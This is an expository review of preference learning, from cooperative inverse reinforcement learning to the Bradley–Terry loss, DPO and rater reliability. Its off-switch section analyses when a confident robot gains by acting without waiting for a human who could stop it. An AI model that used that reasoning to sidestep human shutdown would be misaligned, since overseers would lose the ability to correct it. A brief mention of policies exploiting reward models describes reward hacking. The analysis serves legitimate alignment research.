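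*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster method for solving these games, which had been practical to solve only for tiny problems. The method also allows the human to be Boltzmann-rational, as long as the values in the exponent account for the robot's later responses. Such a human teaches the robot but sometimes makes mistakes.

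Malik and colleagues illustrate teaching with a kitchen in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't tell the robot which. Both recipes need bread, so adding bread reveals little about which one the human wants. A teaching human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time if the human were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human does not want soup.

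They then simulated a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes and measured how often the human and robot made the right meal. The rows below show how the simulated human behaved, and the columns show the human model they had trained the robot for. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
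|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The last column shows results for a robot that assumes the usual human model of inverse reinforcement learning. When the human matched that model, this assumption worked better than the others, but the pair still made the right meal less than half the time. With a teacher, the robot got a quarter of the meals wrong, probably because it treated informative actions as noise. Almost any other assumption would have avoided those failures. The human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumption, since success averaged more than 90% with either kind of teacher and 41% with a noisy human who wasn't teaching.

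Small differences in the table mean little. A robot that plans optimally for the right human model can't do worse on average than one that plans for a wrong model. Yet with the perfect non-teacher, the robot scored 70% with the right model and 74% with a wrong one, probably by chance. Malik and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they tried ten human policies, including some with a bias towards waiting.

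It is less clear whether real people teach. In a pilot study, 12 participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with two robots, one trained to expect teaching and one trained to expect none. Ten of the 12 preferred the robot that expected teaching, but it did significantly better only in the hardest condition, with five recipes. The researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show that people teach unprompted, although many participants reported behaving the same way with both robots.

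Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot that ignores teaching can do harm even if the human never makes a mistake. In their task, a human and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The first shape now needs a block at the side. For the second, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. Suppose the human wants the first shape, and the robot gives it a prior probability of 0.25. The human places a block at the side. A robot that assumes a non-teacher with infinite β gives this action probability 1 under the first shape and 0.5 under the second, so its belief in the first rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4. It then builds the second shape, and the human could not have prevented this.

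A robot that expects the person to be teaching it would reason that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, where it could not be misread. It therefore takes the block at the side as a clear request for the first shape. Raters who compare two responses have less room to teach than someone building with blocks. But a rater who rejected the better response to discourage a bad habit would be teaching, and the Bradley–Terry formula would treat that choice as a mistake or as evidence that the rejected response was worse.

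### When a robot should defer

In reward learning, the model of the human affects what a robot infers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this model can also affect whether a robot lets a person stop it. In the game, the robot has a plan but is uncertain of the plan's value to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

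A perfectly rational human would allow good plans and stop bad ones, so the robot can never lose by waiting. A noisily rational human allows a plan of value U with probability σ(βU) and sometimes gets it wrong. (In *The Off-Switch Game* itself, β measures the amount of noise and so runs the other way.)

Suppose, for example, the robot believes its plan is worth +2 with probability p and −2 otherwise, where p is at least a half. Acting at once is worth 2(2p − 1) on average. If the robot waits, the human makes the right decision with probability s = σ(2β), and the average value is 2(p + s − 1). Waiting gains the robot 2(s − p), which is positive only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot is.

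With β = 1, the human is right 88% of the time. A robot that is 80% sure of its plan gains 0.16 by waiting, while one that is 95% sure loses 0.14, so it does better to act without asking. The decision depends on the robot's estimate of β as well as its confidence in the plan. If it wrongly believed that β was 0.5, it would expect the human to be right only 73% of the time and would not wait even at 80% confidence.

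The researchers proved a more general result for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution. The gain from waiting is the variance of that belief times the average slope of the human's response, minus the absolute value of the belief's mean times the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the off switch went off at random. The first term makes waiting more valuable when the robot is uncertain and the human's decision tracks the plan's value. If the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational.

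Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that robots should not always defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. A designer can make a robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in their simulations this also made the robot less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

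The toddler example also shows a weakness of the noise model. A child with β = 0.1 would make the right decision about a plan worth plus or minus 2 only 55% of the time. But if the plan were worth plus or minus 100, the same child would be right more than 99.99% of the time according to the formula. Under the model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but a toddler makes mistakes because they don't understand what the car is doing, which higher stakes would not change.

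Later analyses have disagreed about how to represent a fallible human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) modelled the problem as a game of incomplete information and confirmed that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very sure what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this version treats a non-rational human as minimising utility. If the robot could do the opposite of what it was told, a person who always picked the worse option would be perfectly informative, so it matters whether "irrational" means random or reliably wrong.

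### A reward function as a choice

Designers also make mistakes when they write a reward function by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and was noisily rational about it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in training).

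In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava, and her training maps contain none, so a reward function that punishes lava produces the same training behaviour as one that rewards it. Her choice of reward function is therefore no evidence about the value of lava, and the robot stays uncertain about it. A robot that maximised average reward would ignore this uncertainty, so the researchers had the robot plan for the worst of several reward functions that fitted the evidence. On test maps that were 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward function literally.

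In one version of the method, β can be read as a number of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if it had seen an expert demonstrate it β times. Trusting the designer more therefore has the same effect on the inference as having more evidence.

The researchers drew the reward functions at random or chose them themselves, so the experiments did not test whether people design rewards this way. The model also assumes that errors are independent, which would not hold for a designer who made the same kind of mistake every time. The researchers left such systematic bias to future work. Cautious planning also has a drawback, since the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

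### Comparisons as the simplest case

Jeon and colleagues noticed that these methods share one formula and called it reward-rational choice. To use it, a researcher specifies the set of options C from which the person chose and a grounding ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C.

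If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. Very different kinds of feedback fit this pattern:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or continues as planned |
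| Written reward function | Every function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that function |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that complies, all equally likely |
| Praise or criticism | One or the other | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The grounding can change what feedback means. Experiments have found that people judge a robot against their expectations. A robot that treated praise and criticism as the reward itself would not account for this. Under the grounding in the last row, criticism means only that the robot did worse than the person expected.

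The option set matters just as much, and the researcher often has to guess it. Suppose the first of our driver's three routes, which is the best one, is closed for 100 days and an observer doesn't know. The driver takes the second route about 73 times and the third about 27 times. The observer would correctly infer a reward gap of about 1 between those two routes. But because the driver never takes the first route, maximum likelihood would push its estimated reward down without limit.

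Comparisons largely avoid both problems. The researcher chose the two options, so the set is known, and each option is itself the trajectory being judged. The value of β is still uncertain, as is whether the person's choices follow the exponential rule at all. But each comparison provides limited information because it covers only two trajectories, while a demonstration is evidence against every alternative the person might have chosen. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for refining the robot's estimate.

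The shared formula also lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback. If the choices are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of feedback. A person's decision to press the off switch instead of correcting the robot can also count as a choice that carries information. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

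## How the formula became the training loss of language-model reward models

Robotics researchers began to train machines on people's comparisons of trajectories around 2011, because they wanted to teach tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to two papers from that year, one by Riad Akrour and co-authors and the other by Weiwei Cheng and co-authors. The papers independently introduced what became known as preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came later. These researchers' first methods did not use the Bradley–Terry formula.

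### Learning from comparisons before 2017

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were thinking of robot swarms. The goal concerns the swarm as a whole, so an engineer can't demonstrate what one robot should do, but can see when its behaviour improves. In their method the robot shows a new trajectory and an expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each of which is the share of time the robot spends in one cluster of sensor and motor readings. A ranking support vector machine finds the weights. It tries to score each preferred trajectory at least 1 above the other, and any shortfall adds a penalty of

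max(0, 1 − [r(preferred) − r(other)]).

Akrour and colleagues expected experts to be noisy, and the penalty lets the fitted reward contradict some of their answers. But the method doesn't model the human by assigning a probability to each choice. It requires a gap of 1 by convention and doesn't estimate larger or smaller gaps from how often experts change their minds.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug. It caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy sooner, after two rounds on the drug task and seven on average with the car, but it started with an expert's trajectory. A fixed rule stood in for the human expert in both experiments. On the drug task, for example, it preferred the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of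 tumour size and toxicity.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, did give each answer a probability. Their expert sees two short trajectories that begin in the same state, and prefers the one closer to what some target policy would have done. If D(a) and D(b) are the distances of the two trajectories from the target, the expert chooses a with probability

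Φ([D(b) − D(a)]/s),

where s sets the amount of noise. This is Thurstone's Gaussian model, which Wilson and colleagues took from a 2005 paper on preference learning by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani.

The learner kept a posterior distribution over target policies and used it to choose its questions. On the hill-climbing task, it learned as much from 50 questions chosen for their expected effect on the posterior as from more than 500 random ones. A program generated the answers from the same Gaussian model that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore tested how well the method works when the human model is right, not whether people choose this way.

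The exponential rule appears in Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*. When a person must choose, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to exp(−γ × its cost). Replacing cost with negative reward and γ with β gives the Bradley–Terry model. Holladay and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", with a weight of

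exp(−[difference in cost]²/ε²),

where ε says how large a difference the person tends to overlook. When the costs are equal, all three answers are equally likely. An "about equal" answer is then evidence that the costs are close, which a forced choice would have hidden. In their user study, this method appeared to need fewer questions than methods that forced a choice, with nearly the same accuracy.

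In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) kept a distribution over a continuous range of reward functions and generated each pair of trajectories so that the person's choice between them would rule out as much of that range as possible. They tested the method on simulated driving and then with real users. As in Wilson's approach, the learner's uncertainty determines the next query.

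### The 2017 likelihood

Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-coded features with a neural network that computes a reward at every time step. Akrour and colleagues had suggested that an expert might like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it. In the 2017 experiments, raters compared clips lasting one to two seconds, and the probability of choosing clip 1 was

exp(Σ r in clip 1) / [exp(Σ r in clip 1) + exp(Σ r in clip 2)].

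This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, applied to the total reward of each clip. Because the clips were short, contractors took three to five seconds per question. The researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time.

Because the formula adds up the rewards in each clip, it predicts that raters are more reliable on longer clips if the difference in reward per time step stays the same. Suppose clip 1 earns 0.04 more than clip 2 at each of 25 time steps. The total gap is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose clip 1 73% of the time. Over 50 steps, the gap would be 2 and the predicted share 88%. The sum also gives every moment equal weight, which assumes that raters don't care when in the clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues point out that one could instead discount later moments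 or estimate the rater's own discounting.

Unlike Wilson's trajectories, the two clips usually began from different states. A rater might prefer a clip because the robot started in a better position, but the researchers found that their method still worked.

Raters could also call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, so it contributed

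−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

to the loss, where d is the gap between the two totals. This is smallest at d = 0, so ties pull the scores together. The researchers left out the pairs that raters called incomparable. That avoids treating "I can't compare these" as "these are equally good", but it also means the reward model learns nothing from these pairs about what raters find hard to judge.

Christiano's 10% allowance for random answers raises the reward gap inferred from lopsided choices and also limits how much a single mistaken answer can affect the fit. The table shows each method's penalty for one comparison at different score gaps, where the gap is the model's score for the chosen option minus its score for the rejected one. A gap of −10 means the rater chose an option the model scores far lower.

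| Method | Gap of 3 | Gap of 0 | Gap of −3 | Gap of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking support vector machine, as in Akrour | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise, as in Wilson, scaled to match the logistic curve at a gap of 1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 3.43 | 21.7 |
| Logistic, without random answers | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 10.0 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers, as in Christiano | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.38 | 3.0 |

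When the model includes random answers, the penalty cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. At a gap of −10, the comparison has almost no effect on the scores, because the most likely explanation is that the rater clicked the wrong clip. Under the plain logistic loss, the same comparison pushes the two scores together about 1,200 times as hard. The Gaussian model has the opposite weakness to the 2017 likelihood, because under it a single slip is overwhelming evidence that the scores are wrong.

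In some of the experiments, a program replaced the raters and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The assumed human model gives mistakes some probability, so it was wrong about this program. Agents trained on 700 of the program's answers still performed nearly as well on the simulated robot tasks as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method can therefore tolerate some error in its human model, at least when the choices always favour the better clip.

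### Inheritance or a common source

The 2017 likelihood seems to descend from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in inverse reinforcement learning, and Jeon and colleagues describe it as part of the same line of work. Their account of learning from comparisons includes one paper that uses the Boltzmann model with actively chosen questions, a second that synthesises the questions from scratch, and a third that introduces deep neural networks. These descriptions fit Holladay, Sadigh and Christiano, respectively. Anca Dragan co-wrote the first two of those papers, the paper that introduced assistance games, and Jeon's account. So at least up to early 2017, some of the same people were working on both demonstrations and comparisons.

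Christiano and colleagues describe their sources differently in the 2017 paper. They say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson's. Neither of those papers could have supplied the formula, because one used a support vector machine and the other Gaussian noise. For the likelihood, Christiano and colleagues credit the Bradley–Terry model and the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which is Luce's rule with exponential weights. Their discussion of related work mentions neither Holladay nor Sadigh. A separate paragraph there describes the method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but doesn't discuss where the formula came from.

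Kaufmann and colleagues also place the origin of RLHF in preference-based reinforcement learning, and leave pure inverse reinforcement learning out of their survey. They treat the two separately because demonstrations generally don't determine the reward robustly and require someone who can perform the task well, and because people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

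A third view is that both fields took the formula from older work on choice. *LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) traces the Boltzmann model in robotics to econometrics, where people choose among separate options. Ghosal and colleagues describe a convergence in inverse reinforcement learning. Their account concerns demonstrations, but it makes it more plausible that researchers studying comparisons could have reached the same formula without copying it from that field.

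The evidence favours this third view of the formula, together with Kaufmann's view of the procedure. The loop of showing behaviour, asking for a comparison and updating a reward came from preference-based reinforcement learning, and the likelihood came from psychology and statistics. Still, calling this an independent discovery would be an overstatement. Christiano and colleagues cited Ng and Russell as well as the paper on assistance games, and *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) had already restated inverse reinforcement learning as a problem of eliciting preferences. The missing β in the 2017 likelihood doesn't settle where the formula came from, because Ziebart's method for demonstrations has no separate β either.

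The mathematics is the same whichever history is right. Any result about misreading Boltzmann-rational choices that holds for every set of options also holds for a rater choosing between two.

### From clips to text

Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a particular style and to summarise articles. Liu and colleagues credit this paper with the usual design of a reward model, a pretrained language model with a scoring layer. Raters saw four responses and picked the best, so that they had to read the prompt only once for several comparisons. Each choice contributed

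−log [exp(r(best)) / Σ exp(r(yᵢ))], summing over the four responses.

This is Luce's rule, so the red-bus problem applies here too. Suppose three of the four responses are near-duplicates and the fourth takes a different approach that raters like equally well. Raters might pick the fourth half the time, but under Luce's rule, equal rewards would mean they pick it only a quarter of the time. To fit the data, the reward model has to score the fourth response ln 3, or 1.10, above the others, even though raters are indifferent between the two approaches. This case is plausible because language models often produce several similar responses to one prompt.

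Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairwise comparisons in their 2020 work on summarization. They used the plain pairwise loss, without including a fixed probability that the rater answers at random.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from a ranking. A prompt with nine ranked responses therefore counts as much as one with four, even though it yields six times as many pairs. This average does not exactly match the likelihood of a ranking. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Luce's rule to rankings, the rater first picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. The probability of ranking them in the right order is then 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities instead gives 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.47.

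The two figures are close, but the pairwise products for all six possible rankings add up to only 0.87. The other 0.13 is the probability of cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A rater who ranks responses can't produce a cycle, so the InstructGPT loss assigns some probability to answers that the interface ruled out.

Anthropic's researchers also used the pairwise loss in their 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant. Before training the reward model on raters' choices, they trained it on a much larger set of comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Votes and edits on those sites took the place of raters' choices, so the same formula modelled votes by crowds of users as well as choices by individual raters.

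Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used the strength of each preference. Raters said whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other, and the loss became

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on which of the four answers the rater gave. A second version used margins three times as large. A margin pushes the rewards further apart. In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 raters choose a, the loss without a margin gives a reward gap of 0.99. If all 100 raters had called their choice significantly better, a margin of 1 would raise the gap to 1.64.

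One interpretation of the margin is that a rater perceives the reward gap plus logistic noise, and answers "significantly better" when the perceived gap is more than 1. If d is the true gap, σ(d − 1) is then the probability of an answer at least that strong in favour of a. But a rater who answers "slightly better" is also indicating that the gap isn't large, and the Llama 2 loss doesn't use this information. A full model of the four answers would set upper as well as lower limits on the perceived gap. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 in 2024, reporting that it helped less as the data grew.

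### Direct Preference Optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues showed how to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lay out the derivation. It begins with the best policy for a reward r under the KL penalty,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

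where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Substituting this equation into the RLHF objective for any policy π gives λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

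Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, so λ log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when we subtract them. The gap between the chosen response y₁ and the rejected response y₂ is

λ log [π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ log [π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)].

The last step puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces π* with π, the policy being trained. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(gap). It has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the score of a response is now λ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Training raises this score for chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

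The exponential in the rater model, exp(β r) with β = 1, is an assumption about how someone chooses between two responses, and it could be false. The exponential in the optimal policy, exp(r/λ), follows mathematically from the developer's decision to maximise reward with a KL penalty. If raters followed Thurstone's Gaussian model instead, Φ would replace σ in the loss, but the optimal policy would have the same form. A different penalty would change the log ratios without affecting the rater's formula.

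The two exponentials also differ in strength. Suppose again that raters choose a over b 73% of the time, or with odds of 2.7 to 1. With λ = 1, the policy's odds of writing a instead of b would be 2.7 times those of the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 to the tenth power, or about 21,000. This large factor can build up from small changes, averaging 5% per token over 200 tokens. With λ this small, the policy turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity, unless the starting model strongly favoured the other response.

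The derivation also assumes that the policy can reach the optimum for the fitted reward and that the data determine that reward. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL penalty constrains the policy only at the optimum, not during training. If a response won every recorded comparison, raising its score would always lower the loss, and the penalty would never stop the score from rising. Such responses are common because most datasets record a single choice for each pair.

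Identity Preference Optimization, a 2023 method from a group led by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, addresses this by replacing −log σ(gap) with (gap − 1)². If raters choose a with frequency p, the best-fitting gap is 2p − 1. This is 0.46 for p = 0.73 and 1 for p = 1, where the logistic loss would push the gap to infinity. The new loss changes the assumed relation between choices and scores from a logistic curve to a straight line, whereas Direct Preference Optimization removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry model of the rater.

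### What the language-model loss leaves out

Wilson's and Sadigh's learners kept a distribution over the possible answers, and Jeon's general method has a posterior over reward functions. Jeon and colleagues note that later work often computes only the maximum-likelihood reward, which they describe as a concession to the difficulty of the full calculation. The reward model then no longer records the uncertainty in its estimates. If a wins 8 comparisons out of 10, the estimated reward gap is ln 4 = 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.8. If it wins 800 out of 1,000, the estimate is the same and the standard error is ten times smaller, but both gaps have the same effect on a policy trained on the reward alone.

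As a rough substitute for a posterior, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained several reward models on different resamples of the data, averaged their scores, and asked raters about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Choosing clips this way sometimes made the results worse. The standard language-model recipe uses one reward model and gives raters responses sampled from a policy, without selecting the most informative pairs.

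The training loss also drops the explicit β, which removes the obvious place to record that some raters are more careful than others or that some pairs are harder to judge. Leaving it out seems harmless when there is one kind of feedback and one β for everyone, because β then only sets the unit of reward.

The first language-model losses did not include the 10% floor for random answers used in the 2017 experiments, though the reason for it applies to text as much as to video. Without the floor, a reward model can fit a careless answer on an obvious pair only by shrinking the reward gap between the two responses. If the true gap is very large but raters choose the worse response 5% of the time by mistake, the plain loss is still lowest at a gap of ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

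The method had stopped treating raters as active teachers before it was applied to language models, since raters in the 2017 experiments could only state preferences. InstructGPT raters could rank responses, but they could not use a ranking to explain why a response was bad or to flag a habit that none of the responses on screen showed.

### Where developers still use it

Developers now use several sources of reward, and the Bradley–Terry model is one of the options mainly for tasks whose answers a program can't check. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the final answer with a known solution or run tests, so the reward requires neither raters nor a model of them. *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model, describes using such checks for reasoning tasks and avoiding neural reward models there because the policy might learn to exploit them.

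The same company still trained a reward model for helpfulness with a pairwise loss. An earlier DeepSeek model judged the roughly 66,000 training pairs, so the rater in the formula was an AI system. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a similar mix of methods. Rules score some tasks, a language model compares some responses with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores responses when there is no reference. Skywork AI, which publishes reward models for others to use, trained its *Skywork-Reward-V2* series (2025) on 26 million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

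Other developers have AI judges compare responses during training. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI had the model rank its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. This method does not fit a separate score to raters' choices. The judge's standards come from its earlier training and from the criteria, so the question of how people choose now applies to those earlier stages and remains unanswered.

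Generative reward models, which write out some reasoning about a response before judging it, lie between the two approaches. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to train them by reinforcement learning on human comparisons. A pairwise model sees both responses and receives a reward of 1 if it picks the one the rater chose. A pointwise model scores each response separately and receives the reward if it gives the rater's choice the higher score.

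Neither reward depends on how large the gap should be. Suppose 73% of raters prefer *a*. A pairwise judge that picks *a* with probability q gets an average reward of 0.73q + 0.27(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the best judge always picks *a*, just as it would if 99% of raters preferred it. But the Bradley–Terry likelihood is highest when the predicted share is 73%.

Feng and colleagues restore the likelihood. Their model writes reasoning about a response and then answers whether the response is good. The response's strength w is the probability of a "yes", averaged over the reasoning the model might have written. The predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is w(a)/[w(a) + w(b)], which is Zermelo's 1929 rule. If the probability of a "yes" is 0.8 for a and 0.3 for b, the model predicts that 73% of raters prefer a.

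The researchers compared methods on three sets of preferences, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics, with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs each. Their own method did best on all three. The other generative methods were often unstable and frequently did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers designed the winning method, but their case did not depend on the ordinary reward model doing well.

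Feng and colleagues call Bradley–Terry the most commonly adopted statistical model for this purpose, and Liu and colleagues also present it as standard in their 2026 survey. Both describe the research literature. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about how they train their reward models, so it isn't clear how much of the reward in those systems still comes from a Bradley–Terry fit. Public reports show that Bradley–Terry is still used for open-ended tasks, increasingly with AI raters, but is used much less than before where a program can check the answer.

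### What the loss assumes

A developer who fits the pairwise loss, with or without a separate reward model, makes five assumptions about the raters:

1. **One shared reward.** Every rater's choices follow the same reward function, and each response has a single score that applies whatever it is compared with. Disagreement between raters is noise.
2. **A logistic link.** The log odds of a choice rise in a straight line with the reward gap. Mistakes become rarer without limit as the gap grows.
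3. **Equal reliability.** One β applies to every rater, every prompt and every pair, however tired the rater or difficult the text.
4. **Independent errors.** One mistake doesn't make another more likely. Errors therefore average out as the data grow, including errors by the same rater and errors about similar responses.
5. **Raters who see and judge what matters.** The reward that drives their choices is the one the developer wants. A false claim that no rater notices, or a confident tone that most raters like, would otherwise count towards the reward.

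## The rationality coefficient and raters of unequal reliability

The pairwise loss gives every rater the same β, but raters differ in expertise, attention and effort. Using one β for all of them distorts the learned reward, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two responses.

### Fixing the scale

Choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so measuring β requires choices between options whose rewards are already known. Kaufmann and colleagues call such a known reward a calibration reward. Suppose we tell a rater to maximise a known score, and the rater picks the better option 73% of the time when the two scores differ by 2 points. The log odds of picking the better option are about 1, and dividing by the 2-point gap gives a β of about 0.5 per point.

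Without calibration data, a researcher can choose a unit only by imposing a constraint, such as requiring the raters' values of β to average 1 or setting the most reliable rater's β to 1.

The unit of reward matters once λ is fixed, because the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is their difference in reward. A reward model fitted with β set to 1 learns gaps that are β times the true ones, so training on it with penalty λ gives the same policy as training on the true rewards with penalty λ/β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses, the true gap is 1, and λ = 0.5. If the raters have β = 0.5, the trained policy writes the better response 73% of the time. If they have β = 2, it does so 98% of the time.

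A developer who retunes λ for each reward model can undo this, but not if reliability varies within the dataset. Suppose specialists with β = 2 label medical prompts and hurried contractors with β = 0.5 label requests for poems. With a single λ, training would change the policy's medical answers much more than its poems, even if the true reward gaps were the same.

### Pooling careful and careless raters

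Suppose a careful rater with β = 2 and a careless one with β = 0.25 judge every pair equally often. The developer pools their answers and fits a gap to each pair with β = 1:

| True gap | Careful rater picks the better response | Careless rater picks the better response | Pooled share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 56.2% | 72.1% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 62.2% | 80.2% | 1.40 |
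| 4 | 99.97% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

When the true gap doubles from 2 to 4, the fitted gap grows by only a third. On close pairs, the fitted gap is roughly the true gap times the two raters' average β, which is about 1.1. On lopsided pairs, the careless rater makes nearly all the mistakes, so the fitted gap grows by close to that rater's β, 0.25, for each unit of true gap.

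Changing λ can't repair this compression. With λ = 0.5, true gaps of 2 and 4 would multiply the policy's odds by 55 and about 3,000, but the fitted gaps multiply them by 16 and 41. Lowering λ to 0.35 restores the factor of 55 for the smaller gap but raises the factor for the larger gap only to about 200.

Both raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but their pooled answers do not. If three responses have rewards spaced 2 apart, the pooled answers imply a gap of 1.40 between neighbouring responses and 1.86 between the outer pair. Under the product rule, the outer gap must be the sum of the two smaller ones, which is 2.80. A reward model therefore has to compromise, and if all three pairs are equally common, maximum likelihood gives 1.15 for neighbouring responses and 2.30 for the outer pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from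 Pairwise Comparison Data?* that standard practice assumes the data follow the model, and that it has been unclear what the fit recovers when they don't.

In this example the reward model still ranks the responses correctly, because both raters judge every pair equally often. It may rank them incorrectly if the raters judge different pairs. Suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The careless rater compares a with c, where the true gap is 1, and chooses a 56% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.25. The careful rater compares b with c, where the true gap is 0.5, and chooses b 73% of the time, so the fitted gap is 1.0. The reward model then scores b above a by 0.75, although a is better by 0.5.

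A developer who sends close calls to specialists and easy-looking pairs to generalist contractors could end up ranking responses in the wrong order. Collecting more comparisons the same way would only make the developer more confident in that order.

If the developer knew who made each choice and that one rater's β was eight times the other's, dividing each fitted gap by the rater's β would put a back above b. The developer could estimate that ratio from a single pair that both raters had judged many times. On a pair with a true gap of 1, for example, the careful rater's log odds are 2 and the careless rater's are 0.25, a ratio of eight.

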